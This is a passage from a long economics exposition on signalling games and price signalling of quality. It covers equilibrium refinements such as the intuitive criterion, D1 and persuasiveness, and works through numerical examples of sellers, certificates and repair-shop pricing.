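The derivation assumed that the schedule has a slope, but the schedule is the unknown and might have jumps or kinks. Mailath (1987), in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types*, proved that, under some technical conditions, a separating schedule that satisfies the incentive constraints must be smooth if either of two further conditions holds. One is that the schedule starts at the right point, which here is s(1) = 0. The other is a monotonicity condition similar to single crossing, which Mailath also showed to be necessary and sufficient for a strictly rising or falling schedule to satisfy the incentive constraints. Mailath and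 von Thadden (2010), in *Incentive Compatibility and Differentiability*, extended the result to several standard finance models that the original theorem did not cover, including one in which a firm's owner signals the firm's value by keeping a stake in it.

Mailath's theorem describes what a separating schedule must look like. Riley (1979), in *Informational Equilibrium*, asked whether such a schedule can survive competition among buyers. He proved that with a continuum of quality levels there is no Nash equilibrium, so whatever offers buyers make, at least one would want to change its offer. His later survey makes clear that this result applies when buyers announce their offers first.

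Suppose that in the example above every output from 1 to 2 is equally common, and one buyer offers 1.01 to anyone who sends no signal. Sellers with outputs up to about 1.15 prefer this offer because they net less than 1.01 under the schedule. Their average output is about 1.08, so the buyer profits and the schedule collapses at its lower end.

Riley's remedy was to let other buyers react to such an offer. A rival can then lure away the best of the sellers it attracted, which makes the offer lose money, so a buyer who foresees this will not make it. Riley proved that exactly one set of offers survives when buyers anticipate these reactions, and he called it the reactive equilibrium. It is the separating schedule that deters imitation at the lowest cost, and Noldeke and van Damme (1990) call it the Riley outcome.

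How reassuring this is remains debatable, because it depends on assumptions about how rivals would respond. Riley himself wrote in the survey that such assumptions are a poor substitute for a proper dynamic model. He also noted that the original non-existence result depends on every type of seller being worth hiring. If the worst sellers have better options elsewhere, a flat offer at the bottom can attract too many of them to be profitable, and an ordinary equilibrium can exist as long as signalling costs fall fast enough with quality. The non-existence problem does not arise when sellers move first.

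### What separation costs

The best seller in this market produces 2, spends 0.75 on the signal and nets 1.25. Everyone else nets less, and the worst seller nets 1. If every output is equally common, everyone would receive 1.5 in a pool where nobody signals. Revealing types through the signal leaves every seller worse off than pooling, including the best. Buyers don't gain either, since competition makes them pay what the work is worth in both cases. On average, sellers lose about 0.40 of the 1.50 they would receive in the pool.

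If a seller refused to signal, buyers would assume it was the worst and pay it 1. The best seller spends heavily to distinguish itself from the sellers just below it, who spend nearly as much to distinguish themselves from those below them, and so on.

In Spence's two-type example, even the more productive workers net less by studying than the 1.5 everyone would earn if nobody studied. All the workers would therefore prefer a market without the signal, even though each is acting rationally.

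Whether a seller gains from separation depends on who else is in the market. The mixture of sellers changes the pooled price but not the schedule, which depends only on the incentive to imitate. If most sellers were near the bottom and the average output were 1.1, those producing more than about 1.56 would gain from separation.

*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) derives a formula for the share of the benefit that signalling destroys. In its model, types start at zero. If payment is proportional to output and the cost of the signal is inversely proportional to output, as here, every type spends half of what it gains from being recognized. If the cost were inversely proportional to the square of output, the share would be a third. The loss is larger when types start at 1, because the worst sellers can then imitate better ones at a reasonable cost. The best seller is then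 paid 1 more than the worst and spends three quarters of that on the signal.

A harder test does not reduce this waste. If each unit of the signal costs every seller twice as much, sellers need only half as many units to deter the same imitators, so they spend the same amount. Frankel and Kartik proved that this holds whenever a signal's cost equals its difficulty multiplied by a factor for the seller's type. Raising the stakes also leaves the wasted share unchanged. A test reduces the waste if it gives good sellers a larger *relative* advantage. If the cost fell with the cube of output, the best seller in the market above would net about 1.53, slightly more than in the pool.

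Competition for a limited number of contracts increases the waste from signaling. In Frankel and Kartik's simplest tournament, N candidates signal for a single prize and waste (N − 1)/N of what they could gain, which is half with two candidates and nine tenths with ten.

These figures exclude what buyers can gain by using the information. Frankel and Kartik also analyzed a labor market in which firms tailor their investments to the worker they hire. In that market, separation is worthwhile if workers differ enough or if able workers have a large enough advantage in signalling. Separation can also be worthwhile when it keeps capable sellers in a market they would otherwise leave.

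### Higher-cost sellers cannot sell more

Any seller can write any number on a quotation at no cost, whereas a certificate can cost one type of seller more to obtain than the other. So if a price or bid is the only signal, the types can separate only through its effect on how much the buyer pays and how often the seller gets the job.

Take two sellers who differ only in what the work costs them, with c₁ lower than c₂. The first chooses a price or bid that gives it a chance q₁ of selling and an expected payment of T₁. The second chooses one that gives it q₂ and T₂. Neither must gain by copying the other:

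T₁ − c₁q₁ ≥ T₂ − c₁q₂

T₂ − c₂q₂ ≥ T₁ − c₂q₁

Add the two inequalities. The payments appear once on each side and cancel, which leaves:

(c₂ − c₁)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0

Since c₂ is greater than c₁, q₁ must be at least as large as q₂. The higher-cost seller therefore cannot sell more, or win more often, than the lower-cost seller. This result does not depend on what the buyer values or on the payments.

Suppose capable work costs a seller 60 and less capable work costs 20, and a buyer wants to hire capable sellers 90% of the time and less capable ones 50% of the time. Raising the chance of being hired from 50% to 90% adds 0.4 × 60 = 24 to a capable seller's expected cost, so the buyer must raise its expected payment by at least 24. The same change adds only 0.4 × 20 = 8 to a less capable seller's expected cost, so that seller will quote as a capable one does and gain at least 16. Offering more for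 the capable seller's quote increases this gain, because the less capable seller can collect the extra money too.

Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, states the general version for a buyer who sets the rules of a tender but cannot observe quality, which is also the supplier's cost. Payments that make every supplier reveal its type exist if and only if the chance of winning never rises with cost. A buyer who sees only bids therefore cannot favor the better, costlier supplier under any rules. It can at most stop favoring the cheaper one, by treating some bids alike and choosing among them at random.

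Prices and bids can sort sellers by cost but not directly by quality. A buyer can infer quality only by already knowing how it relates to cost in that trade. If good work takes more time and better materials, good sellers have higher costs. A high price can then be evidence of quality only if it loses the seller some business, because every seller would charge it if it sold just as well. Albrecht, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Search with Private Information*, found this pattern in a model of posted prices, in which sellers of better goods charge more and find buyers less often. If low bids win in such a trade, the winner tends to be the seller with the lowest costs, who may also do the worst work.

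If skill makes the work quicker, a low bid can instead indicate a capable seller. An experienced translator may need half the hours of a novice and produce a better text. The capable seller then has the lower cost, and a buyer who takes the lowest bid can also get the best work. The buyer therefore cannot tell from a low bid alone whether it indicates good or poor work, because that depends on whether skill lowers or raises the cost of the work in that trade.

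The result assumes that sellers differ only in the cost of the work. It doesn't apply here because the certificate adds a second difference. When k is 60, a less capable seller can do the work for 40 less than a capable one but must pay 60 more to pass for capable. The buyer could then hire certified sellers every time and the others only half the time, even though the certified sellers have the higher cost of work, as long as the others do at least as well with fewer sales as they would by paying for a stand-in.

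## What a buyer should conclude from an unexpected price

When every capable seller takes the free test, the cost of a stand-in, k, determines how much buyers learn from the certificate. The same market has another equilibrium in which nobody takes the test and buyers pay everyone 70. If a seller then presents a certificate, the buyer can't use Bayes' rule to infer the seller's type, because the share of sellers with a certificate is zero for both types and the likelihood ratio is therefore zero divided by zero.

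The buyer can therefore believe anything. Suppose buyers think that only a less capable seller would get a certificate, so they pay 40 for certified work. A capable seller can't cover its cost at that price, and a less capable one would lose 30 in revenue and also pay k. Nobody takes the test, so nobody discovers whether the buyers are right. Nobody takes it either if buyers just think a certified seller is no more likely than average to be capable, because they then pay at most 70 and no seller gains by getting certified. This pool can hold even if k is 1,000, when no less capable seller would ever hire a stand-in.

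Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out only threats that no belief about the seller could justify. Competing buyers can't threaten to pay a certified seller nothing, because even less capable work is worth 40 to them. But they can pay 40 if they believe the seller is less capable, which Kreps and Sobel describe as threatening with beliefs. This is an unusual kind of threat since, as Rasmusen points out, the uninformed side doesn't choose its beliefs and would carry out the threat because it thinks they are correct.

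One way to settle what buyers should believe is to assume that some unexpected actions are accidents. If stray certificates reached both types equally often, they would be as uninformative as the free education in Rasmusen's job market, and the pool at 70 would remain an equilibrium. Accidents can also eliminate a pooling equilibrium. In another version of that job market, where workers produce 2 or 12, everyone may study and earn 7, because employers assume that anyone who hasn't studied is less able. If one worker in a thousand of each type is unable to study, uneducated workers are also average, so the others can stop studying without losing pay. What buyers should believe therefore depends on which accidents are common, and the theorist rarely knows that. The best-known tests assume instead that the seller acted on purpose.

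### Who could gain at best

The *intuitive criterion* rules out any type that would lose by sending the unexpected signal even if buyers responded as favorably as they reasonably could. According to Kreps and Sobel, Grossman introduced the idea informally in 1981, and Cho and Kreps codified it in 1987. With k at 48, it works like this:

1. In the pool at 70, a capable seller earns 10 and a less capable one earns 50.
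2. The most that buyers could reasonably pay a certified seller is 100, which is what they would pay if they were sure it was capable.
3. At that price, a less capable seller would earn 100 − 20 − 48 = 32, which is less than 50. A capable seller would earn 40, which is more than 10.
4. Only a capable seller could have hoped to gain, so the buyer should conclude that the certified seller is capable and pay 100.
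5. A capable seller who expects this reaction takes the test, and the pool fails.

A less capable seller earns 80 − k if buyers fully believe it, so the argument works whenever k exceeds 30. If k is 20, such a seller would earn 60, so buyers cannot rule out that a certified seller is less capable. They may then keep paying 40 for certified work, and the pooling equilibrium passes the test.

In *Lecture 3*, Wolitzky (2024) presents the reasoning as an imaginary speech in which the seller says it would have had no reason to send this signal if it were the wrong type. The speech is free, but getting the certificate that comes with it is costly for a less capable seller.

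### Who would gain more often

Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed a family of stricter tests called divinity, of which economists use *D1* the most. Under D1, the buyer considers every response that could be reasonable, not just the one most favorable to the seller, and asks which type each response would attract. If every response that would make one type willing to deviate would make another type strictly better off by deviating, the buyer puts no weight on the first type.

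In the pool at 70, a capable seller gains from the certificate if buyers pay more than 70 for certified work. A less capable seller gains only if they pay more than 70 + k. When k is 20, prices between 70 and 90 attract only capable sellers and prices above 90 attract both. No price attracts only less capable sellers, so a buyer who follows D1 concludes that the certified seller is capable and pays 100. The same is true for any k above zero, so the pool fails even if a stand-in costs 1. If k is zero, the two thresholds are the same, so the buyer can't infer the seller's type from the certificate.

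Plain divinity is less drastic because the buyer need not rule out the less eager type. The buyer must not think that type more likely than before, so a certified seller would be paid at least 70.

D1 can eliminate a harmless pool and leave a wasteful one. When k is 20, the only other equilibrium is the one in which everybody gets the certificate and buyers still pay 70. In that equilibrium, buyers don't expect to see a seller without a certificate. A capable seller would gain by skipping the test only if buyers paid it more than 70, but a less capable one would gain at any price above 50, because it would save the 20 it spends on the stand-in. Buyers therefore assume that an uncertified seller is less capable and pay it 40, so everyone keeps getting certificates. Each less capable seller is 20 worse off than in the pool without certificates, and nobody is better off. Kreps and Sobel find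 more generally that pooling can survive criteria like D1 only at the highest available level of the signal.

### Why the tests favor the least costly separation

A seller either has a certificate or doesn't, but there is no upper limit on hours of training. If each hour costs a less capable seller 1 and a capable seller 0.5, any requirement from 60 to 80 hours can separate the types. The two types can also pool at various amounts of training, including none.

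In the equilibrium that requires 70 hours of training, a capable seller spends 35 and earns 5. If a seller had only 61 hours, buyers could still conclude that it was capable, because a less capable seller would earn at most 100 − 61 − 20 = 19 with that much training and earns 20 with none. A capable seller can therefore stop at 61 hours and still be believed. The same argument rules out every requirement above 60 hours.

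The pool with no training also fails. A less capable seller would not train for 40 hours, because it would earn at most 40 instead of the 50 it gets in the pool, so a buyer must conclude that a seller with 40 hours is capable. A capable seller would therefore deviate to 40 hours, where it earns 20 instead of 10. In any pool with some training, a capable seller can also add enough hours to distinguish itself from less capable sellers. The only remaining outcome is separation at exactly 60 hours, called the Riley outcome, in which capable sellers train just enough to deter imitation.

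With three or more types, the intuitive criterion is too weak to give this result. Suppose some sellers are experts whose work is worth 160. The buyer can rule out a less capable seller only if that seller would lose by sending the signal even if it were taken for an expert. A capable seller that sends such a signal can count on being paid only 100, which may not be worth the effort. D1 is strong enough to give the result. Wolitzky reports that Cho and Sobel (1990) extended it from Spence's job market to all signalling games in which every type ranks the buyer's responses the same way, prefers higher ones, and satisfies single crossing.

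### One bad seller in a hundred

The argument for 60 hours does not depend on how many sellers are less capable. Suppose 99 sellers in a hundred are capable. In the pool without training, buyers pay 99.4, so capable sellers earn 39.4 and less capable ones earn 79.4. This pool still fails the intuitive criterion. A less capable seller with one hour of training would earn at most 79, less than in the pool, so buyers should conclude that anyone with one hour is capable. A capable seller would then earn 39.5, 0.1 more than in the pool.

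But separation at one hour is not an equilibrium, and the tests again leave only separation at 60 hours. Capable sellers then earn 10 and less capable ones 20. Both are much worse off than in the pool, and buyers gain nothing. If every seller were capable, nobody would train and each would earn 40, but if even one in a million were less capable, the capable sellers would earn only 10. Kreps and Sobel describe this problem using a market with 99% good cars and 1% lemons, and call it perhaps the least appealing aspect of these results.

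Joseph Stiglitz found the flaw in the reasoning itself. His objection, which Zeng (2025) works through in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, applies to this example as follows. If buyers take one hour of training as proof of capability, all capable sellers will train. Buyers must then conclude that untrained sellers are less capable and pay them 40. A less capable seller can no longer earn the 79.4 that made training unattractive. It now earns 20 without training and 79 with one hour, so it trains too. Buyers who foresee this will treat a seller with one hour of training as average and pay 99.4. A capable seller would then earn 38.9 after paying for the training, which is less than it earned in the pool, so it has no reason to deviate.

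The intuitive criterion changes what buyers believe about the surprising signal but not what they believe about the usual one, although the two beliefs cannot both be right. Cho and Kreps knew about this difficulty, and Zeng quotes their admission that the criterion "is not completely intuitive."

### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, proposed that buyers should read an unexpected signal as an attempt to move to another equilibrium in which that signal is normal. Roughly, one equilibrium defeats a second if some types send a signal in the first that no type sends in the second, and all of those types do at least as well in the first, with at least one doing better. An equilibrium is *undefeated* if no other equilibrium defeats it.

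When 99% of sellers are capable, a pool in which everybody does one hour of training defeats separation at 60 hours. Nobody does one hour under separation, and both types prefer the pool, where capable sellers earn 38.9 and less capable ones earn 78.4. The pool with no training defeats the one-hour pool in turn.

The answer now depends on the mix of sellers, as common sense suggests. If only 40% of sellers are capable, the pooled price is 64. A capable seller earns 4 by pooling and would earn 10 by separating, so separation defeats the pool. The answer switches when half the sellers are capable, because a capable seller then earns 10 either way. In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) found that this idea matched choices in their experiment better than the intuitive criterion did.

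The undefeated equilibrium refinement often leaves more than one equilibrium. When k is 48, capable sellers earn 28 in the partly pooled equilibrium and 10 in the pool without certificates, while less capable sellers earn 20 and 50. The partly pooled equilibrium does not defeat the pool, because some of the sellers who use the certificate are less capable ones who would earn more in the pool.

Zeng's own criterion, *persuasiveness*, deals with this by following the reaction one step further. Capable sellers prefer the certificate, so they leave the pool. Buyers then pay uncertified sellers 40, so less capable sellers can't keep the 50 they hoped for. They can earn at most the 20 they get in the partly pooled equilibrium, so buyers should expect that equilibrium. In ordinary signalling games with single crossing, persuasiveness selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type.

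Persuasiveness also applies when sellers already use every signal, whereas the other tests apply only to unexpected signals. Suppose a certificate costs capable sellers 35 and less capable sellers 70, and half of all sellers are capable. In a separating equilibrium, capable sellers earn 5 and less capable sellers earn 20. Both types would earn more by pooling, 10 and 50 respectively. But separation passes the intuitive criterion and D1, and is undefeated, because some sellers have certificates and others don't, so neither choice is unexpected. Zeng uses a similar example from Cho and Sobel. In some games, though, equilibria displace one another in a circle, so none is the most persuasive.

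Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, avoided separation where it makes no sense in another way, by letting groups of neighboring types deviate together. So economists have several defensible rules, and in the 99% case they give different answers about whether capable sellers should each spend 30 on training or nothing.

### Beliefs from experience

A different approach is to ask how buyers would form a belief about a rare signal. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) models large populations of buyers and sellers who don't know how the other side behaves and learn from their own dealings. New sellers try unusual signals to see what happens, so rare signals do occur and buyers can apply Bayes' rule to them.

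In their introductory example, a high type and a low type can each stay out and earn 0, or enter. If the other side responds well to entry, the high type earns 2 and the low type earns 1. If it responds badly, the high type loses 2 and the low type loses 3. Both types may stay out because they expect a bad response. This outcome passes the intuitive criterion, because the low type could gain by entering, but it fails D1.

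Suppose the same players meet repeatedly and initially expect a bad response more often than a good one. Players who care only about their current payoff never enter, so they never learn whether that expectation is wrong. Patient players experiment, and the high type keeps trying at least as long as the low type because its payoff from entering is always 1 higher. The other side eventually learns that entrants are likely enough to be high types and begins to respond well. In one numerical example, this happens if players value the next period's payoff at 92% or more of the current one.

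In the full model, types for whom a signal is relatively more attractive send it at least as often as the others. Buyers with enough experience should therefore not think worse of a seller for sending it. For the certificate with k at 20, this means paying a certified seller at least 70, well below the 100 that D1 implies. When k is above 30, Fudenberg and He's stronger result for most games rules out the less capable seller, as the intuitive criterion does. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, their 2017 companion paper, adds the assumption that players know one another's payoffs. A less capable seller who knows that no buyer will pay more than 100 has no reason to experiment with a certificate that costs 48.

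This foundation avoids Stiglitz's objection because the surprising signals are sent while people are learning. But it requires strong assumptions. Sellers must be patient, and buyers must live long enough to see rare signals many times and must learn each seller's type after the deal. A company that hires translators every week may come close to meeting these conditions, but a homeowner choosing a roofer does not.

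Wolitzky also describes a 2021 model by Denti in which the buyer has to pay to observe the signal. The buyer will not pay to check for something that never happens, so a threat to punish it is not credible. In the pool where every seller holds a certificate, buyers would stop checking, so less capable sellers would stop hiring stand-ins.

### An odd quotation

An unexpected price can be evidence of capability only if the types would gain or lose different amounts by quoting it. Suppose every seller quotes 70 and gets the job, and then one quotes 85. If the buyer refuses, a capable seller loses the 10 it would have earned, but a less capable one loses 50. A capable seller should therefore try the higher quote if the chance of acceptance is above 40%, and a less capable one only if it is above about 77%. Both would gain if acceptance were certain, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither.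 Under D1, the buyer should conclude that the seller is capable.

If a buyer always accepted 85 on those grounds, every seller would soon quote it. The learning argument supports only the weaker conclusion that capable sellers have less to lose and so try high quotes at least as often as less capable sellers do. That is not enough to justify paying 85. The work is worth 85 on average only if the probability that the seller is capable is at least 0.75. If both types are equally likely before the quote, capable sellers would have to quote 85 at least three times as often as less capable ones.

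The inference reverses if skill lowers the cost of the work. If the capable seller's cost were 20 and the less capable seller's were 60, the less capable seller would have only 10 to lose, and an unexpectedly high quote would point to the less capable seller instead.

A quote of 65 is harder to interpret. Either type of seller could have won the job at 70, so neither gains by asking for less. The reason must be something the model leaves out, such as an empty order book, an arithmetic error or a plan to charge for extras later. Until the buyer knows the reason, and which type of seller it applies to more often, the low price is not evidence of capability either way.

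## When a high or low price signals quality

When a seller posts one price for many customers, raising it usually loses some of them and keeps the rest, whereas a seller who quotes for a single job either gets it or doesn't. The lost sales can make the posted price a signal because, like a refused quotation, they reduce a low-cost seller's profit more than a high-cost seller's.

### A high price that a low-cost seller won't copy

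Suppose a repair shop posts a price of p per job. It sells 10 − p jobs if customers think it is capable and 6 − p if they think it is less capable. Each job costs a capable shop 4 and a less capable shop nothing.

If customers could see the shop's type, a capable shop would charge 7, sell 3 jobs and earn (7 − 4) × 3 = 9. A less capable shop would charge 3, sell 3 jobs and also earn 9. But customers see only the price, and a less capable shop that charged 7 would earn 21 if customers believed it was capable. Customers therefore can't infer from a price of 7 that a shop is capable, so a capable shop has to charge more to show that it is.

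| Price | Jobs sold if customers think the shop capable | Capable shop earns | Less capable shop earns by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 9.83 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.7 |

At a price of 9, a less capable shop earns no more by copying than by charging 3 and being honest. Going from 7 to 9 loses two sales, which costs the capable shop 4 and an imitator 12. (Copying also stops paying at prices of 1 or less, but a capable shop would lose money there.)

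Separation is possible at prices from 9 to about 9.83. If customers took the capable shop for less capable, it could earn at most 1, by charging 5 and selling one job. It would earn less than that by separating at a price above about 9.83. The intuitive criterion selects 9, the price in this range that earns the capable shop the most.

According to the abstract of *Pricing to Signal Product Line Quality* (1992), a monopolist with a high-quality product line prices as if customers knew its quality but its costs were higher than they are. In the example, 9 is what a shop known to be capable would charge if each job cost it 8 instead of 4.

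Under separation, the capable shop earns 5 and the less capable one earns 9. Baye and Harbaugh (2021) point out in *Good, Better, Best* that the less capable shop must earn more when a high price is the only signal. It can always charge the capable shop's price at a lower cost, so it would copy that price unless it already earned more. A shop that could choose its type in advance would then have no reason to become capable. In *A Dynamic Model of Price Signaling, Consumer Learning, and Price Adjustment*, Osborne and Shapiro (2014) simulated a monopolist that chooses both its quality and its price, and found that price signalling led it to raise prices and lower quality.

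As with training, the mix of types determines whether a capable shop prefers to pool. If half of all shops are capable, a pooled shop sells 8 − p jobs, and a capable one earns at most 4, less than the 5 it earns by separating. Once more than about 62% of shops are capable, both types would earn more by pooling, although the intuitive criterion still selects separation.

All of this depends on the two types having different costs. If a job cost both types nothing, they would earn the same from the same price and reputation. A shop of either type would earn 9 by charging 9 and being taken for capable, or by charging 3 and being taken for less capable. Both types would then be indifferent between the two prices, and they would separate only if capable shops happened to charge 9 and less capable shops 3.

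To signal quality, a higher price must also reduce sales. In the model in *Is More Precise Word of Mouth Better for a High Quality Firm?* (2021), every customer in a separating equilibrium would buy whether the firm charged the low-quality price or the high-quality one. A low-quality firm could then charge the higher price without losing any customers, so no separating equilibrium exists, and the firm sets the same price whatever its quality.

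### When the better seller is also the cheaper one

Good work doesn't always cost more to do. Heinsalu (2018), in *Competitive pricing despite search costs if lower price signals quality*, gives the example of a garage that changes tires with a specialized machine, which is better and quicker than doing it by hand. A large insurer can have lower overheads per policy than a small one and be less likely to fail.

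With the costs in the example swapped, a job costs the capable shop nothing and the less capable one 4. If customers could see each shop's type, both shops would charge 5. The capable one would sell 5 jobs and earn 25, and the less capable one would sell 1 job and earn 1.

Since customers can't see the types, the capable shop has to charge something that the other won't copy. An imitator earns (p − 4)(10 − p), which is no more than 1 if the price is at most about 4.17. At that price the capable shop earns 24.3, so proving its type costs it less than 3% of its profit. When the capable shop had the higher cost, it gave up 4 out of 9. (A price of 9.83 or more would deter imitators too, but the capable shop would earn at most 1.7 there, and it can earn 9 just by letting customers take it for less capable.)

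| Which shop has the higher cost | Less capable shop charges | Capable shop charges |
|---|---|---|
| The capable one | 3 | 9 |
| The less capable one | 5 | 4.17 |

The more expensive shop is better in the first market and worse in the second. A customer who knows only that one shop charges more, and who thinks the two kinds of market equally likely, therefore has no reason to prefer either shop. To infer quality from a price, as from a bid, the buyer needs to know how cost and quality are related in that trade.

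Liability law can change whether a high or a low price signals quality. If customers can sue over faulty work, or a regulator fines it, each job carries an expected penalty that is larger for a less capable seller. *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) summarizes the pair's earlier model of product safety, in which a high price signals a safe product when consumers bear most of the loss from accidents, and a low price does when the firm bears most of it. A high price could therefore signal good work in one country and poor work in another with different liability rules.

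### Customers who can already tell

Some customers know the trade or have read reviews, and can tell a capable shop from a less capable one. In the first market, where capable work costs 4, nobody who recognizes a less capable shop will pay it more than 6, so an imitator that charges more sells only to uninformed customers. The larger the share of informed customers, the less the capable shop has to raise its price to deter imitators.

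| Share of customers who are informed | Lowest price that deters imitation | Capable shop earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 25% | 8.61 | 6.42 |
| 50% | 7.65 | 8.58 |
| 57% or more | 7.00 | 9.00 |

When 57% of customers are informed, the capable shop can charge 7, the same price it would charge if everyone were informed. The other 43% can rely on that price as a sign that the shop is capable, because a less capable shop would lose too many informed customers by charging it.

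*High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (Bagwell and Riordan, 1988) presents a theory of new products in which a high-quality product starts with a high price. The price signals quality because losing sales hurts a low-quality seller more, since its costs are lower. As more consumers learn about the product, the price falls toward its ordinary level.

Reading the table from top to bottom as the history of one shop requires further assumptions, which Yehezkel (2008) lists in *Signaling quality in an oligopoly when some consumers are informed*. New customers must arrive each period and leave at the end of it, they must not see earlier prices, and word must spread at a rate that doesn't depend on how much the shop sells. The assumption that customers don't see earlier prices is strong for anything sold online, because a customer who could look up the launch price would already know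 the shop's type from it.

Separation can work even without a difference in cost if enough customers are informed. Suppose a job costs both types nothing and half of the customers are informed. A capable shop can charge 7.65 and earn 18. If it didn't try to convince the uninformed customers, it would earn at most 16, so it strictly prefers to separate. An imitator charging 7.65 would earn 9, because the informed half of its customers would know its type. In this example, separation works once about a third of customers are informed. Judd and Riordan reached a similar conclusion in 1994 for a monopolist whose customers each have some evidence of their own about the product.

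In Wolinsky's *Prices as Signals of Product Quality* (1983), sellers choose their quality, and customers get some information about that choice without any effort. Wolinsky showed that there can be an equilibrium in which each price signals exactly one quality. Each price is above the marginal cost of the quality it signals, and the gap is wider when customers' information is poorer.

The reason for the gap is easy to see if the seller in the two-seller example can choose between good work, which costs 60, and poor work, which costs 20. Suppose a share α of buyers notice poor work in time and refuse it. At a price of P, good work earns P − 60 per buyer, and poor work earns (1 − α)(P − 20). The seller does good work only if:

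P ≥ 20 + 40/α

A high price can give the seller a reason to do good work, because the seller loses the mark-up on each buyer who notices bad work and walks away. If every buyer notices, a price of 60 is enough. If 80% notice, the price has to be 70, and if half notice, it has to be 100, which is all that good work is worth to the buyer. With fewer informed buyers than that, no price the buyer would pay is high enough.

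### Repeat customers and advertising

Repeat business can change whether a high or a low price signals quality. In the first market, suppose each customer of a capable shop returns and brings it a further profit of R, while a less capable shop's customers never return. The capable shop's effective cost of a first sale is then 4 − R. If R is less than 4, it is still the higher-cost shop and signals with a high price. If R is more than 4, it becomes the lower-cost shop and signals with a low one.

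When R is 8, the capable shop charges 1 for a first job. It sells nine jobs, loses 27 on them and earns 72 from the customers who return, for a total profit of 45. A less capable shop that copied the price would earn 9, the same as it earns without copying. So an introductory price below cost can be evidence of quality, because only a shop that expects its customers to return can afford it.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the best-known model of this kind in 1986, and added advertising as a second signal. As Daughety and Reinganum summarize it, costs and repeat sales determine whether a good seller signals with a high price, a low price, or a price backed by advertising. The advertising can work even if it contains no information about the product. Erdem, Keane and Sun explain in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* (2008) that it generates first sales, which are worth more to a seller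 whose customers come back.

Suppose custom or regulation fixes every shop's price in the example at 5. A less capable shop earns 5 honestly and would earn 25 if it passed for capable, so a visible advertising budget of 20 deters it from imitating a capable one. The capable shop earns 5 from first sales and 40 from repeat customers, which leaves 25 after paying for the advertising. If it didn't advertise and customers took it for less capable, it would sell only one first job and earn 9, so it prefers to advertise. But if shops were free to set their prices, the capable shop would charge 1, skip the advertising and keep 45. Pure spending is the more expensive signal here because the low price also brings in customers who return.

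Overgaard and a co-author (2005) modeled a market without repeat purchases, in which advertising raises demand directly. The high-quality firm then charges more and advertises less than it would if consumers knew its quality, and under fairly mild conditions it also advertises less than the low-quality firm. This is because a firm with high unit costs gains less from each sale that advertising brings in. A large advertising budget may therefore suggest low quality for a once-in-a-lifetime purchase, although it suggests high quality for products that people buy repeatedly.

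### Two prices from the same seller

A shop that offers both a basic and a better service may not need to distort its prices. In the first market, for example, one shop could sell both services to separate groups of customers, all of whom can see both prices. It would charge 3 for the basic service and 7 for the better one, and earn 9 from each.

The shop would gain nothing by switching the labels. It would earn 21 by selling three basic jobs at 7, but lose 3 by selling three of the better jobs at 3, for a total of 18, the same as with the correct labels. If customers could see only one of the prices, the shop would gain 12 by charging 7 for the basic service. Baye and Harbaugh proved that, in their linear model, undistorted prices can separate the two products exactly when the better one, correctly recognized and priced, sells no more units than the basic one.

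The buyer can learn from the comparison which of a seller's two services is better, but not whether the whole range is good, because the model assumes that one service is of high quality and the other is not.

### Competing sellers

Price competition normally drives prices down to cost, but it can't if prices are to reveal quality. A less capable seller who earned nothing at its own price would copy a capable seller's price whenever copying was profitable. To prevent this, the less capable seller's own price has to stay above its cost, so that it earns something without copying. Signalling therefore tends to weaken price competition.

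In Daughety and Reinganum's model, any number of firms sell somewhat different products, and each firm knows only its own quality. Quality here means something no warranty can cover, such as the comfort of a mattress or the diligence of an estate agent. Low-quality firms always charge more and earn more than they would if consumers could see quality. In markets where consumers value the product highly, high-quality firms also gain from consumers' ignorance, provided there are enough of them. A high-quality monopolist, by contrast, always prefers informed customers. Daughety and Reinganum therefore suggest that licensing professionals could make a market more competitive and lower prices.

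A high price can signal quality even when many firms compete. Janssen and Roy (2010), in *Signaling quality through prices in an oligopoly*, studied firms whose products differ only in quality. They found equilibria that fully reveal quality, in which high-quality firms charge high prices and low-quality firms choose theirs at random from a range. High-quality firms may keep their market power even as the number of firms grows without limit.

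In other models, prices fail to separate competing sellers. In *Price Competition and Advertising Signals* (1999), Hertzendorf and Overgaard analyzed two firms with equal costs, one with a high-quality product and one with a low-quality product. Both firms know which product is better, but consumers don't. Suppose consumers' values for the better product are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each consumer values the other product half as much. If consumers knew which was better, the high-quality firm would charge about 29 and the low-quality firm about 7, and the low-quality firm would earn about 2 per potential customer. When consumers don't know, the low-quality firm could earn nearly 9 by also charging 29, because customers who see identical prices split evenly between the firms.

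The high-quality firm can respond by raising its price, which makes copying less profitable and sends more customers to the low-quality firm when that firm is honest. This is enough if the products differ a lot. If they are close substitutes, a higher price loses the high-quality firm too many customers, and Hertzendorf and Overgaard proved that price alone can't separate the two firms. Advertising can separate them. The high-quality firm doesn't advertise when the gap in quality is large, advertises more as the gap narrows, and cuts back again as the products become almost the same, since it then has little to gain from proving the difference. Heavy advertising is thus a sign of a moderate gap in quality, and the size of the budget doesn't measure how much better the product is.

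Yehezkel added informed customers to a similar market and found that prices need not fall as they do in Bagwell and Riordan's model. When few customers are informed, a low-quality firm has an extra reason to copy a high price, because two firms charging the same high price are in effect colluding. The high-quality firm prevents copying by advertising and by charging less than it would if everybody were informed. As the share of informed customers grows, the high-quality firm's price rises above the level it would charge if everybody were informed, then falls back to it. Buyers therefore can't conclude that a new product is poor because its price is rising.

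*Price competition with uncertain quality and cost* (Heinsalu, 2019) models two firms that each know only their own type and have customers who differ in how much they will pay. Heinsalu notes that full separation can fail in this market, as it does in Hertzendorf and Overgaard's duopoly model. If good quality costs more to produce, the good firm charges the same as the bad firm or more. If good quality costs less to produce, the good firm charges less than the bad firm when customers can't see quality and more when they can.

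### When finding a price takes effort

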